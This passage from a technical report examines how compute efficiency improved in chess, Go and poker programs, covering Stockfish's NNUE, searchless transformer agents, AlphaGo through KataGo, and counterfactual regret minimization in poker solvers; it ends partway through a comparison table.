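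NNUE's speed depends heavily on processor instructions that handle many numbers at once. Its accumulator holds 16-bit integers, so a processor with 256-bit instructions (AVX2) can add 16 at a time and needs 16 additions for 256 weights. One with 512-bit instructions (AVX-512) needs 8, and one that adds a single number at a time needs 256.

Hardware also influenced the design. The engine programmer H. G. Muller guesses in the forum discussion *256 in NNUE?* that the designers found the size of the first layer by trial and error, "heavily influenced" by what these instructions can do. Programmers still adapt the code to the hardware in small ways. In December 2025 a programmer sped up the threat updates and tested the change on processors with one variety of AVX-512. The new code won 300 more games than it lost out of 30,240, a gain of about 3 Elo points (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251201-1626*,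 2025).

In a match on a new computer, those 3 points would count as software progress, although the same change might add nothing on an older one. The 2020 announcement had already said that the network's advantage depended somewhat on the hardware.

### Playing without search

Stockfish uses a small network so that it can search more. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) instead used large networks and no search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the 15.3 billion scores. The largest had 270 million parameters (adjustable weights). It scores every legal move once and plays the one with the highest score.

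This agent earned a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs on the site. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings in the two groups are hard to compare, that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may punish the agent's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The agent also played Stockfish's choice of move when its own five best moves all looked almost certain to win, because it otherwise tended to drift between winning plans without finishing the game.

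Search still made the networks much stronger in the tournament. A Leela network scored 2418 when it looked only one move ahead and 2858 with 400 simulations per move. AlphaZero rose from 1992 to 2470 in the same comparison. Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per position, scored 2935.

Leaving out search does not necessarily save compute. The 270-million-parameter agent from Ruoss and colleagues uses about 427 billion floating-point operations per move. The later layers of the original NNUE need about 35,000 operations per position, counting a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Stockfish could run those layers about 12 million times with the compute the agent uses for one move, which is more positions than it searches per move in the fast games its developers use for testing. The comparison is rough because NNUE uses integer arithmetic and search requires additional compute. Ruoss and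 colleagues acknowledge that their models are too slow to do well in tournaments with compute limits.

### Transformers in Leela

Leela's programmers had meanwhile been replacing convolutional networks, the kind AlphaZero used, with transformers. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information only from neighbouring squares. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) gives the example of a piece on h8, which takes at least seven layers to affect the network's representation of a1, although a bishop can cross that diagonal in one move. In a transformer, attention lets every square draw on every other square in a single layer. The project's best transformer was nearly 300 Elo points stronger than its best convolutional network when both played their first-choice move without search, and it had fewer parameters and used less computation.

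Attention does not by itself account for where the squares are, so designers have to add that information. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, compared three ways of doing this in a network of 6 million parameters. The best one, which learns a separate relation for each pair of squares, matched the move choices in the training games 59.3 percent of the time, against 57.4 percent for the simplest. That gain of 1.9 percentage points was slightly larger than the gain from doubling the size of the network, which was about 1.5 points at this scale.

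They then compared their networks with earlier ones, all without search. The last three rows of this table come from a follow-up paper, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). Both studies fix the Ruoss agent's rating at 2299. "Policy" agents play the move the network ranks first, and "value" agents evaluate the position after each legal move.

| Agent | Elo | Billion operations per move |
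|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy | 1620 | 1.77 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, 6 million parameters, policy | 2105 | 0.21 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters, value | 2299 | 427 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, 243 million parameters, policy | 2347 | 12.8 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, 243 million parameters, value | 2385 | 256 |
| Leela convolutional network, 195 million parameters, policy | 2096 | 12.5 |
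| Monroe and colleagues, 191 million parameters, policy | 2374 | 7.6 |
| Monroe and colleagues, 191 million parameters, value | 2466 | 152 |

Monroe and Chalmers conclude that their networks beat AlphaZero's with 8 times less computation and match the Ruoss agent with 30 times less. Most of the factor of 30 comes from comparing a policy agent, which runs its network once to choose a move, with a value agent, which runs it once per legal move (counted as 20 times in both studies). When both are value agents, Monroe and Chalmers' uses only 1.7 times less computation (256 against 427) and is 86 Elo points stronger. The AlphaZero comparison is fairer because both agents run the network once, although a later version of the Ruoss paper rates AlphaZero's policy network at 1777 instead of 1620, which shrinks the gap in strength by about a third.

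The 2026 follow-up changed the representation of the squares again, so that the relations between them vary with the board position. In small networks, this gained 83 Elo points over the simplest representation, or matched its strength with about 60 percent of the parameters and computation. The cleanest comparison in the table is with Leela's convolutional network. The transformer is almost the same size but 278 points stronger, and it uses 40 percent less computation.

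The advantage is smaller, but still present, when the engine searches. In 2,000 games at three speeds, Leela with the new transformer was consistently more than 100 points stronger than Leela with the convolutional network. Monroe and colleagues compare this with a gain of about 46 points from 14 months of work between Stockfish 16 and 17. Leela won three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running online competition, ahead of Stockfish, including a knockout in which it beat Stockfish in the final. These wins are weak evidence of which engine is more efficient, because such events include few games between any two engines and there is no common unit of compute for Leela's graphics processors and Stockfish's ordinary ones.

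### Counting the cost of training

All of these comparisons, like the time-odds matches between Stockfish versions, leave out training compute. For a chess network, the largest part of that compute goes to producing the training examples.

The first Stockfish networks learned from millions of positions that an engine had evaluated with a moderate-depth search. In June 2021 Stockfish adopted a network trained on games that Leela had played against itself (Leela Chess Zero, *The importance of open data*, 2021). According to the engine developer Connor McMonigle in the forum thread *NNUE training set generation*, Leela supplied the target evaluations for most of the positions used to train Stockfish 14's network. With Stockfish 18, the project moved to a training system that can use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, whose network is much larger than Stockfish's.

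Monroe and Chalmers give enough detail to estimate how much computation such data required. Their largest network trained on 500 million Leela games of about 200 positions each, or 100 billion positions. In the run they describe, Leela searched 600 positions for each move, so the games took as many as 60 trillion network evaluations. Training the new network took 3.7 million steps of 4,096 positions, or about 15 billion examples. If each example is equivalent to three evaluations, because training also requires a backward pass, that is about 45 billion evaluations. Producing the games therefore took about 1,300 times as many evaluations as training on them. The network that played the games was less than half the size of the new one, so the ratio in floating-point operations is probably closer to 500.

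If each of Stockfish's 100 billion positions also took about 600 evaluations, the full set required about 60 trillion. At 40,000 per second, one machine would need about 48 years. This estimate could be off by a large factor, because Leela's networks have varied in size and its search can reuse earlier results. The searchless agent also depended on a lot of earlier computation. Ruoss and colleagues report that scoring its training moves took 8,864 days of Stockfish time, or about 24 years if run one after another.

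How much of this compute to count towards Stockfish depends on the purpose of the comparison. Leela's games already existed and were free to use, so the Stockfish project spent almost nothing on them. An estimate of the compute needed to reach Stockfish 18's strength from scratch would have to include the compute used to generate all of those games. A player who wants to analyse a game cares mainly about play-time compute, because training happens once and its compute is spread across everyone who uses the engine. Suppose 100,000 people each run Stockfish for an hour a week, and the network lets them get the same analysis in half the time. They would save about 11 machine-years every week, and if all the machines cost the same to run, the savings would offset 48 machine-years in about a month.

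Developing the older, hand-written evaluation also took a lot of computing, because the Stockfish project tuned it by playing huge numbers of test games on volunteers' computers. That testing continues with the network. According to Monroe and colleagues, the project keeps thousands of processor cores busy and tests more than 10,000 possible improvements a year, and Stockfish 16's release notes mention tens of thousands of cores. Even 1,000 cores running all year would use 1,000 core-years. A comparison that counted the computing for Leela's games but left out the test games behind the hand-written evaluation would overstate the extra computing the network needed.

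## How much compute did AlphaGo and its successors need?

Stockfish's programmers replaced a hand-written evaluation that already worked well, but Go programmers never had one, because influence and territory depend on the whole board and are hard to capture in simple rules (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). DeepMind's Go programs therefore learned to evaluate positions. From AlphaGo in 2016 to MuZero in 2019, each new program did without something its predecessor had needed, and the published matches show the programs getting stronger. The published information on their training compute is much less complete.

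### From human games to learned rules

For AlphaGo, DeepMind trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human experts' games to predict the expert's next move, and then improved it with games against itself. A separate value network learned to predict the winner of those games. During play, a Monte Carlo tree search used the policy network to narrow down the moves. The search evaluated positions by combining the value network's estimate with the results of rollouts, quick games that a smaller, faster policy played to the end.

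In DeepMind's later tests, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 ran on 176 graphics processors (GPUs) and was rated 3,144. The version that had beaten Lee Sedol ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks, and was rated 3,739. DeepMind (2017) rated the earlier program Crazy Stone at about 1,900.

AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, had no human games, no rollouts and no second network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that sees only the stones on the board and outputs both a policy and a value. It learned by the cycle of search and imitation that AlphaZero later took over. At each step of a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest value of

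Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network assigns to it, and N is how often the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves the network gives a high probability and shifts towards moves with good average results.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move. It overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using 4 TPUs while the older version used 48. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days, produced 29 million games, and reached a rating of 5,185.

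To test which changes mattered, Silver and colleagues also trained four networks on the same games and gave each the same search. A more modern design, in which layers add their input back to their output, gained over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks gained about another 600. When they trained the new network on human games instead of self-play, it became better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting from scratch.

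AlphaZero, which followed in December 2017, dropped two steps from AlphaGo Zero's training. AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't work in chess. It had also tested each new network against the current best one and kept it only if it won 55 percent of the games. AlphaZero instead updated one network continuously, and it used 800 simulations per move. Without the rotations and reflections, it was probably somewhat less efficient at Go.

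Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero to play Go using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. After 34 hours and 21 million games, it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40, a lead of about 70 Elo points. Generating the games took 19 TPU-years. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero's main Go run, citing the 2018 journal version of the AlphaZero paper.

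MuZero removed the rules from the search. AlphaZero used them to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, three learned functions do this work:

- The representation function turns the board into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the next hidden state and any reward.
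- The prediction function turns a hidden state into a policy and a value.

MuZero trains its representation, dynamics and prediction networks together. It takes a position from a stored game, runs the next five moves through its model, and corrects the predicted rewards, policies and values at each step. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a Go board. The program still checks which moves are legal in the current position, but not in the positions its model generates.

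MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero at 800 simulations per move, using about 20 percent less computation per simulation. But each training example requires running its model six times, so learning the rules moved some of the computation from play to training.

| Program | Training games | Training compute | Hardware in play | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 30 million human positions, then self-play | Several months; Hernandez and Brown had too little information for an estimate | 48 TPUs | Elo 3,739 |
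| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | About 1.6 trillion network evaluations | 4 TPUs | Beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | About 9 trillion evaluations of a network twice as deep | 4 TPUs | Elo 5,185 |
| AlphaZero | 21 million | About 3.4 trillion evaluations; 19 TPU-years from the preprint, 41 according to Wu | 4 TPUs | Beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero | Not reported | 1,016 third-generation TPUs for an unreported time | 800 simulations, about 0.1 seconds per move | Slightly above AlphaZero |

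The evaluation counts are rough estimates that multiply the number of games by 200 moves per game and by the simulations per move. They assume that the 40-day run also used 1,600 simulations per move. The totals could be well off because games vary in length and a search can reuse earlier results, but the ratios between programs should be more reliable.

### What a short training time hides

After eight hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. Training time is a poor measure of efficiency here because AlphaZero used 5,000 chips, which do as much computing in eight hours as one chip does in four and a half years.

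Counting only the chips that train the network would be even more misleading. AlphaZero's 64 training TPUs were about 1 percent of the total. The network updates processed 2.9 billion positions, which is equivalent to roughly 9 billion evaluations if updating on a position takes as much compute as three evaluations. Generating the games took about 400 times as much compute. A developer could also use the same amount of compute by running fewer chips for longer, so estimating compute requires the number of chips, their type, and the running time.

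### The eightfold gain at Go

Hernandez and Brown reached their eightfold figure for AlphaZero over AlphaGo Zero in two steps. They took a 4.4-fold reduction in total floating-point operations from an earlier OpenAI analysis, *AI and Compute*. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so they multiplied:

4.4 × (700,000 / 390,000) ≈ 8

The asterisk means that the result comes from one group's work over a short time. A single group can make several improvements in quick succession and then none for years.

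A more serious problem with the figure is that the calculation doesn't specify which of AlphaGo Zero's two main runs it uses. The 4.4 seems to come from the 40-day run. That run's network updates processed 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions on a network twice as deep as AlphaZero's, which is 4.4 times the work of AlphaZero's 700,000 batches of 4,096. But the AlphaZero preprint compares AlphaZero's progress at Go only with the three-day run. If the 390,000 steps refer to that run, the calculation divides the compute used in the 40-day run by the compute needed to match the three-day run.

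Compared with the three-day run, AlphaZero would have saved no compute. By the evaluation counts above, it would have used about 1.9 trillion evaluations to reach a strength that AlphaGo Zero reached with 1.6 trillion. This is an inference from published totals, and the 390,000 steps may come from the journal version of the run, which seems to have used more compute. Still, the eightfold gain is too uncertain to use as a measure of progress.

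The one-year interval is also doubtful. DeepMind announced the two programs about two months apart, and the gap is a year only if measured between journal publications. An eightfold gain in two months would mean that efficiency doubled every three weeks, which couldn't last.

### The open versions

Outside groups could not easily copy the original AlphaGo, partly because they lacked its large collection of expert games. AlphaGo Zero needed no expert games, and volunteers and companies soon started their own versions, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019). Plaat lists several, including Tencent's PhoenixGo.

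Facebook's ELF OpenGo trained for about two weeks on 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs and won all 20 of its games against top human players. Wu estimates that its training took about 74 GPU-years. Leela Zero used GPU time donated by volunteers (*Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, 2020) and trained for years. These projects showed that the method worked outside DeepMind, but it still took a lot of compute.

Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, trained KataGo from random play on about 27 V100 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, and it ended up stronger than ELF OpenGo. He changed AlphaZero's method in six main ways.

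**Mixed search lengths.** A game produces only one result for the value to learn from, so the value learns best from many quick games. The policy learns best from long searches, which find moves the network would have missed. KataGo therefore uses 600 simulations on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and trains only on the moves with long searches. This averages 225 simulations per move, so the same compute gives 2.7 times as many games as using 600 on every move, and two-thirds as many policy examples. Later in the run, Wu raised the limits to 1,000 and 200.

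**Forced exploration.** AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities so that the search tries unusual moves. But a good move can look bad on its first try, and the search may then drop it. KataGo guarantees each move it tries at the start of the search a minimum number of simulations:

minimum = √(2 × P × total simulations)

KataGo gives a move with a probability of 1 percent at least three or four of 600 simulations. Most of these moves are bad, so before training, KataGo removes any simulations that a move received only because of this minimum. Otherwise the network would learn to play the bad moves.

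A convolutional layer combines information only from nearby points, so KataGo adds layers that calculate averages and maximums over the entire board and pass them back to every point. This helps with ko, a rule against immediate recapture that can make a threat in one corner decide a fight in another.

KataGo's network also learns to predict the opponent's next move. KataGo never uses this prediction in play, but it gives the network more to learn from each position.

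AlphaZero learns only who won each game. KataGo also learns to predict the winning margin and who will own each point of the board. If the network misjudges one corner and loses, comparing its ownership prediction with the final board shows which corner it misjudged.

KataGo's inputs include Go-specific facts, such as how close a group of stones is to being captured and whether a ladder (a forced chase across the board) will succeed. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in training. KataGo also has two small Go-specific rules that speed up the end of the game.

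Wu measured each change by repeating about the first two days of training without it. He then compared the programs at equal self-play compute and estimated how much more training the weaker program would need to catch up. The full version had a rating of 1,329 at that point.

| Removed from KataGo | Elo lost | Extra training needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths | 87 | 1.37× |
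| Forced exploration and subtraction | 53 | 1.25× |
| Whole-board layers | 176 | 1.60× |
| Predicting the reply | 74 | 1.30× |
| Predicting territory and score | 190 | 1.65× |
| Go knowledge | 161 | 1.55× |

The six factors multiply to about 9.1. Wu suspects the true gain is larger, because several of the changes helped more as training went on. Multiplying the factors assumes the gains are independent, and he did not test a version with all six changes removed.

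### Is the fiftyfold saving a fair comparison?

ELF used 74 GPU-years, 53 times KataGo's 1.4. Both used the same type of GPU, but ELF spread its work over 2,000 of them, which wastes some GPU time, so Wu also compared the network computation each program used in self-play. He estimated this from the number of evaluations and the size of the network, and again found a factor of about 50. He had to approximate ELF's total from its average game length and calls the measure crude.

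In each of three 400-game matches against ELF on a single V100, KataGo won between 239 and 254 games, a lead of 69 to 96 Elo points. Two of the matches gave the programs equal time, so KataGo did not save training compute by needing more compute in play. KataGo's training compute may be overstated, because Wu counted every evaluation as if it were on a full-size board, although at least half of the games used smaller boards.

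The comparison is less fair as a test of general methods, because two of the six changes (predicting territory and score, and using Go knowledge) are specific to Go or at least to games like it. Together these two cut compute by a factor of about 2.6, and everything else cut it by a factor of roughly 20.

The six changes account for a factor of 9 of the 50-fold reduction in compute. Much of the remaining factor of about 5.5 has no tested explanation. KataGo started with a small network and enlarged it three times, which I estimate accounts for a factor of about 1.6, based on Wu's cost formula and game counts.

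ELF also ran 1,600 simulations per move, twice AlphaZero's number and well above the 100 to 600 that Wu tested, so part of the gap may reflect ELF's settings. Its developers wanted to reproduce a result and had little reason to minimize compute. A fiftyfold reduction in compute relative to ELF therefore doesn't imply the same reduction relative to AlphaZero, whose TPU time has no simple conversion into V100 time.

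Leela Zero used about ten times as much compute as KataGo. That ratio is probably an underestimate, because Wu did not count the ELF games that Leela Zero also trained on, and he compared the programs at equal numbers of simulations even though Leela Zero's final network was twice as deep. However, bugs slowed the first 10 to 15 percent of Leela Zero's run, which inflates the ratio.

KataGo's developers later used far more compute to make it stronger. By 2022 its newest networks had used over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is 29 times the original run and more than half of ELF's total. In the same paper, opponents trained specifically to exploit KataGo could still beat it, so its rating against ordinary programs overstates its reliability.

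### Planning with fewer simulations

Nearly all the training compute goes into simulations, so running fewer per move reduces the total. AlphaZero's method works poorly with few simulations because the policy learns from how often the search visits each move. A Go position can have 250 legal moves, so a search with 16 simulations never tries most of them, and its visit counts may be no better as a training target than the network's own probabilities.

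Gumbel MuZero, a later DeepMind variant, changes how the search uses a small number of simulations. It adds random Gumbel noise to the network's scores to sample a few distinct candidate moves. It then divides simulations among these moves, drops the worse half, and repeats until one is left. The policy learns from the moves' estimated values instead of their visit counts. If those estimates are accurate, the chosen move is on average at least as good as one drawn from the network's own policy, even with very few simulations.

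Cutting the search from 800 simulations to 16 would reduce the compute per move 50-fold. Total training compute would fall by less if weaker searches meant that the program needed more games. KataGo's results suggest that this effect matters, since its mixture of long and short searches beat every fixed number of simulations that Wu tried, including 100.

### Training and search in the final strength

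After 40 days of training, the AlphaGo Zero network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first-choice move without search. Five seconds of search per move added about 2,100 points, raising the rating to 5,185. If the hardware ran as fast in the rated games as in self-play, five seconds allowed 10,000 to 20,000 simulations, or about 14 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 150 points on average. Jones found about the same gain per doubling for Hex.

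Even without search, the network was almost as strong as the 2015 AlphaGo, which had an Elo rating of 3,144 when running a full search on 176 GPUs. Better methods and more training had replaced nearly all of that search with a single network evaluation. Training and search are hard to separate, though, because the network learned by imitating searches.

Longer searches improved MuZero's play at Go throughout its training, and they helped far more than in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but it kept getting stronger as search time increased to 10 seconds, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which had the game's actual rules.

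KataGo gives a rough idea of how much training adds at a fixed number of simulations. With 1,600 simulations per move, its strongest early network was 1,276 points below ELF, at the level of a strong amateur, and its final network was 76 points above ELF. But the final network needs about 24 times as much computation per simulation. If each doubling of compute adds 150 points, the extra compute during play would account for about 690 of the 1,352 points gained, leaving about half for training.

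## Why do poker programs need so much less compute than they did?

Ordinary tree search, the kind AlphaZero uses, works in chess and Go because both players can see the whole board, but it fails in poker because players hide their cards. The best poker programs used to work out a strategy for the entire game before playing a hand, which could take millions of core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). In 2018, a program that had used 700 core-hours beat two of them.

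### Why hidden cards defeat ordinary search

A chess program can stop looking ahead at some depth and use an estimate of the position's value, because the best move doesn't depend on how the players got there. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a modified rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails when players hide information. The winner gets two points instead of one if either player chose scissors. The best strategy is to choose rock and paper 40 percent of the time each, and scissors 20 percent. Against an opponent who plays this way, every choice earns zero on average.

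Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors chooses first, in secret, and looks one move ahead, assuming that its opponent will play the best strategy, which is to choose each move a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors all appear to be worth zero, so the program might as well choose rock every time. A real opponent would notice, switch to paper and win a point per round. The value of choosing rock depends on how often the program chooses it.

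If a poker player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold whenever that player bets. The value of betting with one hand depends on what the player would do with every other hand, so a program has to plan for all of them together.

The 40-40-20 strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the players take turns in any seat that has an advantage. A strategy's exploitability is how much less it earns than an equilibrium strategy when each faces its worst-case opponent. Always choosing rock has an exploitability of one point per round.

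Poker researchers measure exploitability and winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g). The big blind is a bet that one player must make before the cards are dealt. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g.

### Learning from regret

Most strong poker programs find their strategies with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues introduced in 2007. The program plays against itself many times and records its regret for each action, meaning how much more it would have earned by always taking that action. It then chooses actions by a rule called regret matching:

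probability of action a = R⁺(a) / sum of R⁺ over all actions

R⁺(a) is the total regret for action a, or zero if that total is negative. If no action has positive regret, the program chooses at random.

Here are the first two iterations for the rock-paper-scissors game above. Both players follow the same rule and start by playing at random, so they always have the same strategy and earn zero on average. The regret for an action is therefore the points it would have earned.

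| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Points the action would earn | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Total regret | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Iteration 2: probability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Points the action would earn | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Total regret | +1/3 | +2/3 | −2 |
| Iteration 3: probability | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The strategy swings from random play to always choosing rock, and then mostly to paper. The average of all these strategies approaches the 40-40-20 equilibrium, but after two iterations the average is still far off, at 67 percent rock and 17 percent each for paper and scissors.

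In poker, CFR keeps separate regrets for every information set, which is a decision point defined by what the player can see (their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far). It weights the value of each action by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that point. This probability leaves out the player's own choices, so the program keeps learning about situations that its current strategy rarely reaches, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains.

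CFR saves a great deal of work by handling each decision separately. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that even a toy poker game with 288 information sets has more than 10⁸⁶ fixed strategies. CFR stores only a few numbers for each action at each information set, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of information sets. Efficient versions of the older method, linear programming, need memory that grows with the square of that number.

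CFR also guarantees that after T iterations, the average regret is at most proportional to 1/√T. If both players' average regret is below ε, their average strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium, so guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in exploitability would take 100 times as many iterations.

### Faster updates and the solution of limit hold'em

The Finnish programmer Oskari Tammelin found a much faster version, CFR+, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) credits to "a hobbyist scientist". His main change was to reset any negative total regret to zero after each iteration.

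The rock-paper-scissors example shows why this helps. After two iterations, ordinary CFR gives scissors a total regret of −2. In the third iteration both players mostly choose paper, so scissors would earn 2/3 of a point, but that only raises its total to −4/3, and CFR doesn't choose it in the fourth. CFR+ has reset the total to zero by then, and in the third iteration it chooses rock 25 percent of the time and paper 75 percent. Scissors would earn a full point against that strategy, and in the fourth iteration CFR+ chooses it 44 percent of the time.

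CFR+ also gives later strategies more weight in the average, updates one player at a time, and goes through the whole game tree at each iteration instead of sampling parts of it. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, compared it with ordinary CFR on two kinds of small game:

| Game | Target exploitability | CFR iterations | CFR+ iterations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
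| Matching pennies with uneven payoffs | 0.001 | 3,539 | 343 | 10 |
| Random games with 1,000 choices per player | 0.001 | 510 | 83 | 6 |
| Random games with 1,000 choices per player | 0.0001 | more than 10,000 | 331 | more than 30 |

The saving grows as the target gets stricter, so CFR+ has no single compute multiplier. The earlier *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) found a similar gain of an order of magnitude or more over a version of CFR that also updated one player at a time, which means an iteration takes about the same compute in both methods. CFR+ has the same worst-case guarantee as CFR, so the guarantee doesn't explain why CFR+ is faster.

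Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which all bets have a fixed size. The game has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets after removing equivalent ones, over 300 times as many as the largest game researchers had solved with CFR in 2012. Their program, Cepheus, ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days. Compression reduced storage from 262 terabytes to about 11, and CFR+ suits compression because many of its regrets are exactly zero.

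The finished strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because someone who played perfectly against Cepheus for 12 hours a day for 70 years could not be statistically confident of having an edge.

Tests of older programs show why winnings are a poor substitute for exploitability. A 2007 program lost only 27 mbb/g to Cepheus, but a perfect opponent could have won 298 mbb/g from it. A 2009 program lost less to Cepheus than its 2008 predecessor (19 mbb/g instead of 22), but its exploitability was higher (441 mbb/g instead of 235).

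### Solving the hand in progress

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all of their chips. The two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many even for CFR+. Programs therefore solved a smaller game, called an abstraction, that groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes. An abstraction might treat a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight as the same hand. If an opponent bets $150 and the smaller game has only bets of $100 and $200, the program has to treat the bet as one of those.

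Abstraction cut the game to about 10¹⁴ situations, but it made the programs exploitable. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that a perfect opponent could win more than 3,000 mbb/g from each of four such programs, four times as much as they would lose by folding every hand. Another program, Claudico, lost to professionals by 91 mbb/g in 2015.

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals in 2017. It played the first two of the four betting rounds from a stored strategy. From the third round, it computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand and recomputed it after each opponent bet, so it could respond to the bet's actual size. Each computation had to run to the end of the hand, which would have taken too long in the early rounds, so Libratus still needed a detailed stored strategy for those. Carnegie Mellon says it used about 15 million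 core-hours before play and 1,400 cores during play.

DeepStack, also from 2017, stored no complete strategy. Whenever it had to act, it ran CFR on the next few actions and used a neural network to estimate what would happen after that. The network's inputs include the probability of each hand that each player might hold, because the value of a poker position depends on those probabilities. Moravčík and colleagues trained the network mainly on 10 million randomly generated situations that they had already solved.

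DeepStack considered at most three bet sizes plus going all-in. This left about 10 million decision points, and the program took under five seconds per decision on one consumer graphics card. The DeepStack paper proves that a program of this kind comes close to an equilibrium if its network is accurate and it runs enough iterations. The proof doesn't apply when bet sizes are limited, but without that limit DeepStack would have been too slow.

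### Letting the opponent choose what happens next

Brown and colleagues found a way to stop searching early that takes less compute. When their program, Modicum, reaches its search depth limit, the opponent chooses one of several strategies for the rest of the hand. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent could choose to play always rock, always paper or always scissors. The program could no longer choose rock every time, because the opponent would respond with paper. The opponent has to make the same choice in all situations that look the same to them, so they can't exploit cards they haven't seen.

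Modicum starts from a rough stored strategy, which Brown and colleagues call a blueprint. On the second betting round, the opponent can play the blueprint or one of three versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more. These four options allow many combinations because the opponent chooses separately at each point where the search stops. For example, ten options at each of 100 points would give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

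Brown and colleagues tested three versions of the program against Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, which won the annual computer poker competition in 2016 and 2018 respectively. All three versions used the same blueprint. The table shows each version's winnings in mbb/g with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only, no search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
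| Search, one strategy after the depth limit | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search, opponent chooses a strategy | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Most of the improvement against Baby Tartanian8 came from adding search. Letting the opponent choose among several strategies for play after the depth limit then turned a small loss into a small win. In a separate experiment on a shorter form of no-limit hold'em, search with only one such strategy did worse than rounding an unexpected bet to a familiar size. Search with 16 strategies did nearly as well as having prepared for that bet in advance. Searching to the end of the hand would have meant solving a game about 10,000 times larger.

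Pluribus, described in Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, extended this approach to six players in 2019. Its search let every player, including Pluribus itself, choose among four strategies at the depth limit. Computing the blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

Pluribus also used Linear CFR, which gives later iterations more weight when adding up regrets. The random play of the first iteration makes up 1/100 of the total after 100 iterations of ordinary CFR, but only about 1/5,000 with linear weights. In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm estimate that Linear CFR made the calculation about three times faster. Libratus and Baby Tartanian8 had already saved time by often skipping very bad actions. Pluribus decided whether to skip them once per iteration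 instead of separately for each action, and never skipped any on the last betting round. Brown and Sandholm suspect that these changes made the calculation about twice as fast. They estimate that depth limits saved a factor of 100,000 or more. All three figures are informed guesses, because measuring each effect would have cost too much.

### Which programs can be compared?

The table compares the programs, with margins in mbb/g and 95 percent confidence intervals. For Pluribus, the intervals come from multiplying the published standard errors by 1.96.

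| Program | Game | Core-hours before play | Hardware in play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
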